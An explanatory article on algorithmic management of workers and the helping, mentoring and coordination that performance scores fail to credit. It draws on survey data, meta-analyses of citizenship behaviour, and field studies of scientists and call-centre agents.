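# Algorithmic management and the work that performance metrics leave out

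## What is algorithmic management, and how can it leave work out?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to reward or discipline workers, with or without help from human managers. Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing companies oversee drivers who are not conventional employees, according to a literature review for Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*). Employers in transport, finance, manufacturing and many other sectors now use similar software to manage ordinary employees.

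A scoring system can only credit the work it records, and some useful work barely appears in the data. For example, an experienced worker might show a newcomer how to do the job, or two teams might agree between themselves who will finish a late order. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that algorithmic evaluation leaves out mentoring and informal leadership because they are hard to measure, and that the remaining data are easy to misread without context. The paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

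Much of the software used in algorithmic management is simple, although the word "algorithmic" suggests artificial intelligence. Riso and colleagues distinguish rule-based systems, which apply fixed if-then instructions, from systems that use machine learning to find patterns and make predictions. A program that counts items per hour and sends a warning below a fixed number is rule-based, while a model that rates the tone of a worker's phone calls uses machine learning. The difference affects whether helping and coordinating are counted. A rule-based counter includes help only if somebody has defined an event for it, such as a button that logs a training session. A machine-learning model that analyzes messages could in principle detect help that nobody logged, but it could also make mistakes.

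### From a scan to a warning

Take an invented but ordinary case. Ana picks orders in a parts depot. Each time she takes an item from a shelf, her handheld scanner sends an entry to a log: her worker number, the item, the place, the time. At the end of the shift the software turns the log into formal metrics, meaning quantities that the evaluation system records and uses in a score. Items per paid hour is one, and the share of picks without an error could be another. The software then combines the metrics, for instance as a weighted sum:

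score = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …

Here each m is a metric and each w is the weight the employer, or the software's vendor, has chosen for it. The score is then compared with a fixed threshold or with colleagues' scores, and the result contributes to a decision about pay, shifts, promotion or dismissal.

Suppose that Ana's depot scores workers only on items picked per paid hour and expects 75. Ana picks 80 items an hour while picking. But in a shift of seven and a half paid hours, she spends 20 minutes teaching a new colleague, Tomas, how to handle damaged labels, and 25 minutes sorting out a mix-up with the packing bench that would have sent two pallets to the wrong dock. In the remaining six and three-quarter hours she picks 540 items, so her score is 540 ÷ 7.5 = 72 and she gets a warning. Ben, who picks 76 items an hour all day and helps nobody, passes. In general, a worker who picks p items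 an hour and spends h of T paid hours on other tasks scores p × (1 − h/T).

The depot may well have gained more from the lesson than it lost. If the lesson raises Tomas from 50 to 60 items an hour for the remaining six hours, he picks 60 extra items, while Ana gave up about 27 to teach him. All 60 appear in Tomas's score. If the depot ranks its pickers, the extra items even move him closer to overtaking her.

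In 2020, Kellogg and colleagues proposed a widely cited scheme, summarised by Riso and colleagues, that gives short names to the later steps in this chain: software records and rates workers, then rewards or replaces them. On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, the whole sequence can run in real time with little human involvement, while in conventional workplaces the software more often supports a manager, who keeps some discretion. Both arrangements count as algorithmic management, and the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 also covers systems that only support a decision.

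### How common such systems are

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from under a tenth of workplaces to nine firms in ten, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) draws on interviews in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people for the European Commission. Its questions were stricter, asking about things that managers typically do but that automatic systems sometimes do instead, with little or no human input. Even so, 24% of workers had their shifts allocated this way and 21%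 their tasks.

The highest figures for the use of algorithmic management come from employers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of 15 tools, such as a program that draws up work schedules. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. By contrast, Riso and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European establishments in which 7% used machines or computers to monitor workers' performance or behaviour.

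Much of this software does not score workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that the practices fall into two groups: algorithmic direction (shifts, instructions and, less clearly, tasks) and algorithmic evaluation (rewards, rankings and customer ratings). Health care and manufacturing are high on direction and low on evaluation. A program may set a nurse's shifts, for example, while a person still judges her work. The figures on monitoring and evaluation are therefore more relevant to who gets credit than the headline totals are.

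| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound | EU employees | A program monitors their performance | 19% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Software awards them points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Software ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Software could cancel their shifts over a low rating | 7% |
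| OECD | Mid-level managers | Their firm has a tool for evaluating workers | US 90%, four European countries 35%, Japan 11% |

In Europe, somewhere between one in eight and one in five workers work under software that monitors, ranks or rewards performance, and fewer face an automatic penalty. Managers surveyed by the OECD also reported tools that reward good performance (23% across all countries) more often than tools that sanction poor performance (14%).

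The OECD's *AI and work* reports that more than three-quarters of US managers said their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas European firms most often provide three to five. US workers also report substantial use, though the figures are less striking. Tech Policy Press' *We need better data on workplace AI* cites survey research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University in which more than two-thirds of US workers reported some digital monitoring and nearly 40% reported algorithmic assignment of tasks or schedules.

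Tools that deal with speech and text are less common, except in the United States. There, 55% of firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD. In a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, two-thirds of respondents who do professional work remotely through online platforms reported such monitoring, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Conversations can be monitored without a model that judges them, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the use of such models.

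The survey questions behind these figures show only that a system is in place. Learning what goes into its score requires looking at particular workplaces.

### Task performance, citizenship behaviour and extra-role work

Personnel psychologists have terms for what Ana did in her 45 minutes. Task performance is the core work of a job, producing the good or providing the service, which for Ana is picking. Citizenship behaviour, usually abbreviated OCB for "organizational citizenship behavior", is the helping and supporting that goes on around that work.

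In 1988 the psychologist Dennis Organ defined organisational citizenship behaviour as discretionary behaviour that helps the organisation function and is "not directly or explicitly recognized by the formal reward system". In 1997 he redefined it as performance that supports "the social and psychological environment in which task performance takes place". *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues, 2009) quotes both definitions.

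The revision matters for arguments about algorithms because, under the 1988 wording, formal systems fail to reward citizenship behaviour by definition. If the depot started paying Ana a bonus for teaching newcomers, her teaching would stop being citizenship behaviour, so the claim that scores neglect such behaviour could never turn out false. The 1997 wording does not mention reward. The later definition is therefore the one to use, since it makes it possible to find out whether a given score credits the behaviour.

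Podsakoff and colleagues follow a common division of the category into behaviour aimed at other individuals, which includes helping, keeping the peace and encouraging people, and behaviour aimed at the organisation, which includes following its rules and tolerating less than ideal conditions without complaint. Software records some of the second kind rather well. A time clock, for example, captures punctuality. The doubts about algorithmic scores mainly concern the first kind, along with the informal coordination that keeps one person's work from spoiling another's.

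Extra-role work is useful work outside the formal duties of the job. It overlaps with citizenship behaviour, but what counts as extra-role depends on how the job is defined. If Ana's contract makes her a trainer, teaching Tomas is part of her role, so it is not extra-role work, though it still supports the setting in which picking happens. Morrison (1994), in *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, surveyed 317 clerical workers and found that they disagreed about which behaviours belonged to the job and were more likely to do the ones they considered part of it. A metric built strictly from job descriptions would therefore miss some work that workers regard as their job.

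A measure of task performance can partly stand in for the rest of a worker's contribution, because good workers tend to be helpful ones too. Hoffman, Blair and colleagues (2007), in *Expanding the Criterion Domain?*, pooled 112 studies and concluded that citizenship behaviour is distinct from task performance but strongly related to it. The average correlation between helping colleagues and task performance was 0.56 before adjustment for measurement error, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Differences in one account for a little under a third of the differences in the other. The researchers excluded objective measures that might mix the two, so we can't infer from this figure how closely helpfulness tracks a raw count such as items per hour, which in Ana's case falls because she helps.

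### Three ways to lose a contribution

Ana also does two small things during her shift. As she passes the packing bench, she says something encouraging to a colleague who has just been told off. She also uses a fault-report button on her scanner to flag a mislabelled bay, which saves the next few pickers a wasted walk.

The encouraging word produces no scan or log entry, so no choice of metrics or weights could include it in her score. To count it, the depot would need a new source of data, such as a colleague's report or a microphone. Many workers would rather lose the credit than work near a microphone.

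The fault report is recorded, but its weight w in the formula above is zero. The depot's database stores it with Ana's number and the time, and the maintenance team acts on it. Of the three losses, this is the easiest to fix, because the employer already has the information and only has to decide how much it should count. That decision is still hard, because a bonus for every report would soon lead employees to file too many.

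The system records the 45 minutes with Tomas and the packing bench as a fault. The log shows a gap between scans but no reason for it, and a system that tracks idle time would count the gap as idle. Even without a separate idle-time counter, every minute of help lowers items per hour as long as the calculation divides by paid hours. To correct this, somebody has to supply the missing reason, through a code on the scanner or a supervisor with the authority to change the record.

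Some of these losses hurt Ana more than others. The encouraging word and the fault report don't change her score, so it matches that of an identical picker who did neither. The 45 minutes lower her score below that picker's, to the same level as someone who spent the time on their phone.

### Compared with what?

The algorithm undervalues Ana's work to the extent that its score gives her less credit than a human manager would have given her in the same job. A perfect appraisal would credit her with her share of Tomas's extra items and with two pallets that went to the right dock, but no employer has ever had one. Human managers miss things too. A supervisor on the floor might have seen the lesson, known nothing about the fault report and liked Ben better anyway. If nobody would have noticed the 25 minutes at the packing bench, Ana has still gone without credit, but the algorithm is not the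 cause.

That baseline is probably above zero. *Task Performance and Contextual Performance* (Borman and Motowidlo, 1997) presents evidence that supervisors give task and contextual performance roughly equal weight, and contextual performance is close to citizenship behaviour in Organ's later sense. The baseline will differ between workplaces. A depot that paid by the piece and counted items on paper may have ignored Ana's help just as completely before it bought any software.

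When a manager reads the score before deciding, the comparison is between the manager's decisions with and without it. The score's effect then depends on how far the manager can still use their own judgement, which employers can change. Riso and colleagues describe a study of two Swedish logistics companies where qualitative assessments replaced quantitative output measures. This brought managers' judgement back into appraisal, and workers generally welcomed the change.

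## How much are helping and coordination worth to an organisation?

Groups whose members help each other more tend to perform better, although it is harder to show that helping causes the better performance. The broadest evidence comes from Podsakoff and colleagues, who pooled 38 samples covering 3,611 groups, such as bank branches and sales teams, and calculated how strongly a group's citizenship behaviour correlated with its results. Some samples count towards more than one row below.

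| Result for the group | Corrected correlation with citizenship behaviour | Samples | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.43 | 33 | 2,750 |
| Performance, subjective measures | 0.47 | 19 | 1,249 |
| Performance, objective measures | 0.37 | 17 | 1,598 |
| Productivity | 0.37 | 7 | 718 |
| Efficiency | 0.40 | 3 | 102 |
| Costs | −0.52 | 2 | 54 |
| Profitability | 0.15 | 5 | 143 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.23 | 8 | 478 |
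| Staff turnover | −0.22 | 6 | 936 |

A corrected correlation is one that researchers have adjusted upwards for measurement error. Ratings of helpfulness are noisy, and noise in either measure hides part of the link between them. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. For overall performance, the average observed correlation was 0.35 and the corrected one was 0.43. The formula gives about that correction if both measures have a reliability of 0.81. An employer comparing its own branches would see a correlation closer to 0.35.

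The correlation of 0.37 for objective measures is a safer guide than the 0.47 for subjective ones, because a manager who thinks well of a team may rate both its helpfulness and its results generously. At 0.37, citizenship behaviour statistically accounts for about 14% of the variance in performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 62% of the groups in the upper half for citizenship behaviour would also be in the upper half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

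The figure for costs is the most striking in the table, but it rests on the least evidence, with only two samples and 54 groups. The figure for profitability is also weak, because its 90% confidence interval touches zero and the five samples gave very different results. Podsakoff and colleagues point out that profit depends on market conditions that employees don't control, so helping should affect profit less directly than productivity. That is reasonable, but an employer who cares mainly about profit still has little evidence to use.

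These figures also include every other kind of citizenship behaviour, such as following rules and not complaining, because there were too few group-level studies to analyse help for colleagues separately. Part of the 0.37 may therefore come from staff being punctual and orderly rather than from helping.

*Organizational citizenship behavior and performance* (Nielsen, Hrivnak and Shaw, 2009), a second review from the same year, also pooled 38 group-level samples but found a lower corrected correlation of 0.29. Several factors made the correlation stronger or weaker. The two reviews cover the same field at the same time, so they don't independently confirm each other. A fair reading of both is a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4.

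Later overviews have not replaced these estimates. *Consequences of unit-level organizational citizenship behaviors* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2014) is a narrative review, mostly about how and when citizenship behaviour helps a group. A more recent summary by QIC-WD, a US centre for research on the child welfare workforce, cites work from 2019 on individual employees but still relies on the 2009 meta-analysis for groups.

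### Does the helping come first?

Helping is likely to improve results, because experienced workers can teach newcomers, and staff who sort out problems among themselves leave their manager free for other things. But success might also lead to helping, or merely make people remember more of it. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Bachrach and others, who gave groups feedback unrelated to their actual performance. Groups told they had performed well reported more citizenship behaviour among their members than groups told they had performed badly.

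Podsakoff and colleagues separated studies that measured citizenship behaviour before performance from studies that measured both over the same period. The corrected correlation was 0.56 in the first set and 0.37 in the second. This is some evidence that helping affects performance, because later performance cannot have influenced the earlier ratings of helpfulness or caused the helping.

A correlation between earlier helping and later performance doesn't prove that helping improves performance, because groups that perform well tend to keep performing well. Suppose a depot has an excellent supervisor. Its pickers help each other in March, and the depot does well in both March and September. Helping in March will then predict performance in September even if the supervisor caused both. Ruling this out requires at least adjusting for how the group was already performing in March, which a simple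 correlation does not do.

The lagged figure also rests on only five samples and 453 groups. It is the higher of the two, which is a little odd because one would expect the effect of help to fade over time. Perhaps the five samples differ from the other 28 in some further way. Podsakoff and colleagues leave open the possibility that helping and performance each increase the other.

### When a helpful scientist dies

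Better evidence requires a change in who gets help that is unrelated to how well the group is doing. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) uses the deaths of scientists as such a change. After a death, researchers can observe what collaborators produce without that person, a comparison needed to estimate any one person's effect on a team.

Oettl identified 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 and matched each to a similar scientist who had not died. For each scientist, Oettl measured the yearly output of their co-authors, weighting papers by the standing of the journal and excluding those written with that scientist. The data covered about 19,000 pairs of scientist and co-author.

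Oettl measured helpfulness by counting acknowledgements, the notes in which authors thank people who helped with a paper but are not its authors. Scientists counted as helpful if they were in the top fifth for acknowledgements in *The Journal of Immunology* in any year. They counted as highly productive if they had ever reached the top 5% for both citations and weighted publications.

| Scientist who died | Number | Co-authors' weighted output, relative to the change after the death of a scientist who was neither |
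|---|---|---|
| Helpful and highly productive | 35 | 16% lower |
| Helpful, average productivity | 28 | 14% lower |
| Highly productive, average helpfulness | 17 | No significant difference |

The scientists in the last row had written about 59 papers each by the time they died, twice as many as those in the row above. A university that ranked its staff by publications would have placed them well above that group, yet their co-authors did no worse after they died. The estimates are averages over all the years after a death, so a few months of disruption is unlikely to explain the losses.

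The quality of the co-authors' work fell. After a helpful scientist died, the number of papers they wrote dropped no more than after other deaths, but the papers appeared in less prominent journals and later received fewer citations. A simple count of papers would therefore have missed the loss both in the helper's record and in the records of the people who had received the help.

The kind of help mattered too. Losing a scientist whom colleagues thanked for criticism and advice was associated with a large fall in output, while losing one thanked for technical assistance had no significant effect. Oettl's explanation is that technical assistance is easier to replace.

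Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of helping, because authors may thank powerful people to flatter them. Oettl checked for this by excluding everyone who had edited the journal and, separately, all of the co-authors' papers in it. The results were similar, though the estimates were slightly smaller and less certain in the second check. Prestige alone is also unlikely to explain the results, since highly productive scientists have plenty of it whether or not they help anyone.

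Employers can draw only limited conclusions from this, for two reasons. The finding about productive but less helpful scientists rests on only 17 deaths, and the benefits passed between co-authors, who often work at different institutions. Oettl notes that Waldinger's research on scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed found no effect on the output of the colleagues left behind in the same department. Being in the same department as a good scientist may do little unless the two work together.

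### A randomised trial in a call centre

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, assigned help at random at an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to people who call in. The system distributes calls randomly within each division, so agents there get the same mix of customers. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Agents attributed the gap largely to knowledge, such as knowing when to suggest a product or how to respond to a caller's needs.

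For four weeks in 2017, the researchers gave 653 agents random partners and varied what the pairs did, depending on which sales manager they worked under:

- In the meetings group, agents filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, asked their partner for advice and wrote it down. Pairs who did so could have a free lunch together later in the week.
- In the prizes group, pairs competed for rewards worth about $50 by raising their joint sales, with no set meetings.
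- A third group had both the meetings and the prizes.
- The control group had partners and a public display of joint results, but neither meetings nor prizes.

Another 83 agents, in an office 600 miles away, did not know about the experiment and served as a second control group.

In the working paper, revenue per call rose by 24% in the meetings group and 13% in the prizes group, relative to the control groups. Adding prizes to meetings made little further difference. After the four weeks, the prizes group fell back to the control groups' level, but agents who had held meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more 20 weeks later. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives a more cautious estimate for the meetings, with sales gains of over 15% that also lasted at least 20 weeks.

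The persistence suggests that agents had learned something, since extra effort would probably have faded along with the prizes. Weaker sellers gained most when paired with a strong seller, which also suggests learning. Sandvik and colleagues estimate that such a pairing closed 82% of the earlier gap between weaker and stronger sellers, while pairing two weaker sellers closed 30%.

The meetings were cheap for the company. During the four weeks, they brought in roughly $580 to $720 of extra revenue per agent per week, while lunches, worksheets and prizes cost less than $15,000 in each of the three groups.

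When the strong sellers had a weaker partner, their own revenue per call stayed the same and they took as many calls as before. Like Ana, they got no credit for helping, because the extra sales counted for somebody else, but their own figures did not suffer as hers did. The company based commission rates partly on how agents compared with each other, so an agent on the edge of a pay bracket might in principle have lost money by helping, but the researchers thought this would rarely happen.

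The trial measured the value of help that people had mostly not been asking for. Agents knew who the best sellers were and believed that advice from them would raise their own sales, but mostly hadn't asked for it. One described the lunch as a chance to learn from somebody she would never have had the courage to ask. The first conversation is probably worth more than the twentieth, so gains are likely to be smaller in a workplace where people already ask each other for advice freely.

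### When helping costs more than it brings in

Helping takes time, which is sometimes worth more than the help. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Podsakoff and MacKenzie of 116 insurance agencies, in which agencies with more helping among sales agents had lower sales on a combined index. This too is a correlation, and agencies in trouble may have had more people who needed help. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that helping is always worth the time it takes.

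Ana's lesson shows what the answer depends on. If the helper produces p items an hour and gives up h hours, and the other worker then produces g more items an hour for t hours, the lesson pays when:

g × t > p × h

With the depot's figures, the lesson breaks even after 2 hours and 40 minutes of Tomas's work. If he resigns before then, the depot loses by teaching him. High staff turnover therefore makes teaching less worthwhile, and so does taking the best worker away from valuable work. In Sandvik and colleagues' call centre, helping took almost no time away from other work because agents usually had idle time between calls. But an insurance agent who spends an hour advising a colleague may lose an hour of selling.

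The formula leaves out Ana's work at the packing bench, where she was preventing one team's mistake from becoming another team's problem. The value of that work depends on how much people need each other's work to do their own, which researchers call task interdependence. This is the main condition for help and coordination to benefit an organisation. A picker who sends pallets to the wrong dock also delays packers and drivers, whereas a salesperson who works alone can lose a sale without interrupting anyone else's work. Podsakoff and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment, published by Bachrach and others in 2006, in which the effect of helping on a group's performance depended on how interdependent the task was.

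Interdependence matters less when the help consists of teaching. The call centre agents sold independently, but advice still raised their sales considerably. For advice to help, one person had to know more than the other, and the learner needed enough time to use what they had learned. It seems likely that coordination is worth most where jobs are tightly linked, while teaching can be valuable almost anywhere that workers differ in skill and stay long enough.

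These conditions would also help to explain why the correlations vary so much. Podsakoff and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.20 around the average of 0.43 for overall performance, even after allowing for error. The link is probably weak in some workplaces and much stronger than average in others. They had too few group-level studies to test whether the industry or the way a company pays its staff explains the variation. The effect of pay would be especially useful to anyone designing a score.

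Helping can also harm the helper in ways that may not show up in the group's results for a long time. *Understanding the “Dark Side” of Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, a 2026 talk by the management researcher Mark Bolino, links citizenship behaviour to stress, overload and conflict between work and family. Employees can feel pressured to do it, some do it partly to impress their managers, and people who do a lot of it sometimes tire and do less later.

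Podsakoff and colleagues mention related research in which emotionally exhausted employees did more to help individuals and less for the organisation. This does not show that helping had exhausted them. Across the studies they pooled, employees who helped colleagues more were slightly less likely to leave their jobs, with a corrected correlation of −0.11. The typical helper therefore does not seem to be about to leave, but with a correlation this small, there could easily be a minority who take on far too much. A team that sends every question to the same two people may look efficient, but it could struggle if one of them resigns.

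### How much of this is about morale?

Organ's list of citizenship behaviours came to include peacekeeping (settling conflicts between colleagues) and cheerleading (encouraging them). Managers often have trouble telling either one apart from practical help, so Podsakoff and colleagues treated them all as one category. Their meta-analysis therefore gives no separate figure for keeping up morale, and the category's correlation with group performance could be almost entirely due to practical help.

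The correlation of −0.22 between supportive behaviour and staff turnover comes somewhat closer to showing what that behaviour is worth to an organisation. Podsakoff and colleagues expected supportive behaviour to bring a group together and so make people want to stay. It is just as plausible that people help more because they already like the group. Almost all the research on helping and group cohesion measured both at the same time, so it can't show which causes the other.

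The evidence that helpful people hold groups together is better, though it again comes from science. Samila, Oettl and Hasan (2021), in *Helpful Behavior and the Durability of Collaborative Ties*, studied 11,084 pairs of immunologists, some of whom had lost a third collaborator to an unexpected death. Pairs who lost a helpful colleague kept working together, while those who lost an unhelpful one became 5 to 12 percentage points less likely to do so than matched pairs who had lost nobody.

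The researchers found signs that a helpful colleague makes others more helpful, and that this effect lasts after the colleague has gone. If so, a helper's contribution includes some of the group's later work, which would not appear in any record of the helper's own activity. However, the researchers measured help through acknowledgements and did not ask whether anyone felt better about their work.

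Only the call-centre trial allows a comparison between encouragement and practical advice. Sandvik and colleagues analysed 390 worksheet entries in which agents recorded a partner's recommendations. About 310 contained practical knowledge, such as quoting the full price before mentioning a discount. Most of the rest contained only support, such as "stay positive". Agents who recorded practical advice had larger lasting gains in sales than those who recorded only support. Those who recorded both did little better than those who recorded advice alone.

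The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and part of the difference may come from who gave the advice. Practical knowledge appeared on the worksheets for 93% of the partners who were stronger sellers but only 74% of those who were weaker, so agents who received only encouragement were more likely to have had a weaker partner. Revenue per call may also be the wrong measure, because encouragement that stops somebody from resigning saves the company the cost of a replacement. Staff turnover did not differ significantly between the groups in the trial, but the researchers designed the meetings to spread sales techniques, not to raise morale.

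## Did human managers reward this work?

Human managers did reward helping and coordination, though more in performance ratings than in pay or promotion. Podsakoff and colleagues pooled 168 samples covering 51,235 employees and found that citizenship behaviour had a corrected correlation of 0.60 with ratings of overall job performance, compared with 0.52 for task performance. Taken at face value, this means that being a good colleague helped an employee's rating at least as much as doing assigned tasks well.

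Podsakoff and colleagues give several reasons why managers might count citizenship behaviour, such as helping, when they rate employees. Helpful employees make the manager's own job easier, so the manager may return the favour. Helping is also more voluntary than core work, so it looks like a sign of commitment. Managers may also simply like helpful people. In a 1998 study by Allen and Rush, liking and perceived commitment both helped explain the link between citizenship behaviour and ratings. A manager can act on any of these reasons without working out what the help was worth.

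### When one person supplies both ratings

In most of these studies, the person who rated an employee's overall performance also rated how much citizenship behaviour they showed. A good opinion of somebody can raise both ratings, as with the subjective measures of group performance. Some raters also mark everyone generously, or assume that good workers must be helpful. This same-source problem raises the correlation between the two ratings even if raters give no credit for helping.

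The usual remedy is to get the two ratings from different people, for example by asking a colleague about Ana's helpfulness and her supervisor about her performance. Podsakoff and colleagues compared studies that did this with studies that got both ratings from the same person.

| Behaviour | Corrected correlation with performance rating, same rater | Corrected correlation, different raters | Weight in a combined model, different raters |
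|---|---|---|---|
| All citizenship behaviour | 0.62 | 0.32 | – |
| Aimed at individuals, such as helping | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Aimed at the organisation | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Task performance | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

With different raters, the correlation for citizenship behaviour falls by almost half, to below the correlation for task performance. These stricter figures are based on less evidence, with 17 samples for citizenship behaviour and 11 for task performance.

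The last column accounts for the fact that people who do one of these things tend to do the others. Each weight shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when that behaviour rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same. If ratings follow a bell curve, a one-standard-deviation increase in task performance would lift an average employee's rating to about the 63rd percentile, while the same increase in helping individuals would lift it only to about the 54th.

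The weight of 0.09 probably understates how much managers reward helping, because the two kinds of citizenship behaviour have a corrected correlation of 0.75 and are hard to separate in a statistical model. A manager who rewards being a good colleague in general could look like one who rewards following the rules. An employee who is one standard deviation better at both kinds gains 0.34, about as much as for the same improvement in task performance. This supports Podsakoff and colleagues' conclusion that managers give citizenship behaviour at least as much weight as task performance, but only for the category as a whole. Somebody like Ana, whose extra contribution is mostly helping particular people, would gain less.

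Using different raters can also make managers look less appreciative than they are. A colleague may have seen Ana teach Tomas while her supervisor was in another aisle. Even if the supervisor rewarded all the help he noticed, his ratings would match the colleague's account poorly. But Ana goes unrewarded whether he ignored the lesson or never saw it, so the stricter figures are the better guide to what an employee could expect from a human appraisal.

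### Inferring a manager's formula

Another way round the same-source problem is for researchers to decide how helpful each employee is. In a policy-capturing study, they write short profiles of invented employees and vary how well each one does on several kinds of behaviour. A manager reads the profiles and gives each employee an overall rating. The researchers then run a regression on that one manager's ratings to find the weights that best reproduce them:

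rating = constant + b₁ × task + b₂ × citizenship + b₃ × counterproductive behaviour

Counterproductive behaviour is voluntary behaviour that harms the organisation, such as theft or spreading rumours. The formula has the same form as the depot's score, but the manager has never written it down and may not know the weights.

Rotundo and Sackett (2002), in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*, used this method with 504 managers in 15 organisations in the United States and Canada. The managers supervised accountants, administrative assistants, retail cashiers, machine operators or nurses. Each rated 32 profiles of invented employees on a five-point scale, plus two repeats to check consistency. One cashier, for example, rarely made errors with change, always attended functions that promoted the store's well-being and never gossiped about other cashiers.

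The average weights were 0.50 for task performance, 0.29 for citizenship behaviour and −0.52 for counterproductive behaviour. Managers therefore gave credit for citizenship, but avoiding misconduct mattered much more. When Rotundo and Sackett grouped the 504 managers by similar weights, 417 fell into a group that weighted task performance and misconduct about equally. Another 54 put task performance first, 33 put misconduct first, and no group put citizenship first.

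Individual managers' weights for citizenship ranged from 0.01 to 0.61, so two employees who behaved identically could get quite different credit depending on their manager. Part of the range is due to chance, because 32 profiles are few for estimating three weights. For a typical manager, the random error in each weight would be around 0.1. The managers' age, gender, education, experience and organisation explained little of the variation.

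Real appraisals are probably less consistent than this. Rotundo and Sackett cite a meta-analysis in which two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employees correlated at 0.52 on average. In their own study, managers who rated the same job agreed more closely, with values between 0.71 and 0.79. They suggest this is partly because the managers all read identical descriptions, whereas real supervisors see different parts of an employee's work.

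The average weight of 0.29 is lower than the roughly equal weighting that Borman and Motowidlo described. Rotundo and Sackett cite an earlier study by Motowidlo and Van Scotter in which the two were much closer in actual supervisors' ratings. Task performance explained 13% of the variation in ratings beyond what contextual performance explained, and contextual performance explained 11% beyond what task performance explained. Same-source bias may have raised the second figure. The profiles may instead have lowered the weight for citizenship, because managers saw misconduct in them far more often than they would at work, which could have drawn attention away from everything else. However, when Rotundo and Sackett reanalysed their data as if serious misconduct were rare, the weight for task performance rose and the weight for citizenship fell.

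The profiles also state exactly what the employee did, so the weight of 0.29 is the credit for citizenship behaviour that the manager already knows about. The manager doesn't have to notice the behaviour, remember it at review time or work out who did it.

### Do colleagues and team cultures give more credit?

Lievens, Conway and De Corte (2008), in *The relative importance of task, citizenship and counterproductive performance*, looked for the causes of these differences. They gave similar profiles to 612 nurses, personnel recruiters and sales representatives in Flanders, about half of whom were supervisors. Half, chosen at random, read that the invented employees worked in an organisation where people work in teams and help each other. The rest read about an organisation with the opposite culture.

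On average, task performance accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings that the three kinds of behaviour explained together, citizenship for 33% and counterproductive behaviour for 30%. These weights are not directly comparable with Rotundo and Sackett's because good task performers in the Belgian profiles also tended to be good citizens, as they do in real life, so the method had to divide the variation that both behaviours explained.

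Colleagues gave citizenship more weight than supervisors did (34% compared with 31%), and the team-based culture also raised its weight from 31% to 34%. Lievens et al. acknowledge that both effects are small. Still, the culture effect shows that an employer can influence what people reward, even with a page of description and a few pictures. A real culture that lasts for years might have a larger effect, though the study can't show that.

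The job made much more difference. Citizenship's share was 28% among nurses, 33% among sales representatives and 40% among recruiters, who gave it more weight than anything else. People did not apply a single standard, even when they read careful descriptions of what each employee did.

### What managers add to a productivity count

In *Relationship of organization citizenship behavior and objective productivity to managerial evaluations*, Moideenkutty, Blau and colleagues (2005) compared managers' ratings of 104 unionised pharmaceutical sales representatives in India with productivity figures from company records. Productivity alone explained 9% of the variance in the ratings, while productivity and citizenship behaviour together explained 41%.

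The 41% probably overstates how much credit managers gave for citizenship behaviour, because they appear to have supplied both those ratings and the performance ratings. The 9% for productivity doesn't have this problem, since the productivity figures came from the company. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, which means that only about 60% of the representatives in the upper half on productivity would also be in the upper half of their manager's ratings.

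If the company had replaced its managers' ratings with the productivity figures, many representatives would have ranked differently. Some would have lost credit for helping colleagues, and others would have escaped a low rating from a manager who disliked them. The study can't show which happened more often. Sales also depend on factors such as territory, and a manager may have been right to allow for them.

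### From a good rating to a pay rise

A better rating is worth less to an employee if it doesn't affect pay or promotion. Podsakoff and colleagues found that citizenship behaviour had a corrected correlation of 0.77 with the rewards managers recommended, but only 0.26 with the rewards employees received. For behaviour aimed at individuals, which includes helping, the correlation with actual rewards was 0.17, meaning this behaviour accounted for about 3% of the variation in rewards.

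Podsakoff and colleagues infer that recommendations don't always turn into rewards. A supervisor may recommend a raise that the budget doesn't allow, or that goes to somebody with more seniority. The same-source problem may also explain some of the gap, if the person who recommended the reward had also judged the employee's helpfulness. The figures for actual rewards come from only eight samples. The meta-analysis gives no matching figure for task performance, so rewards may have followed core work only loosely too.

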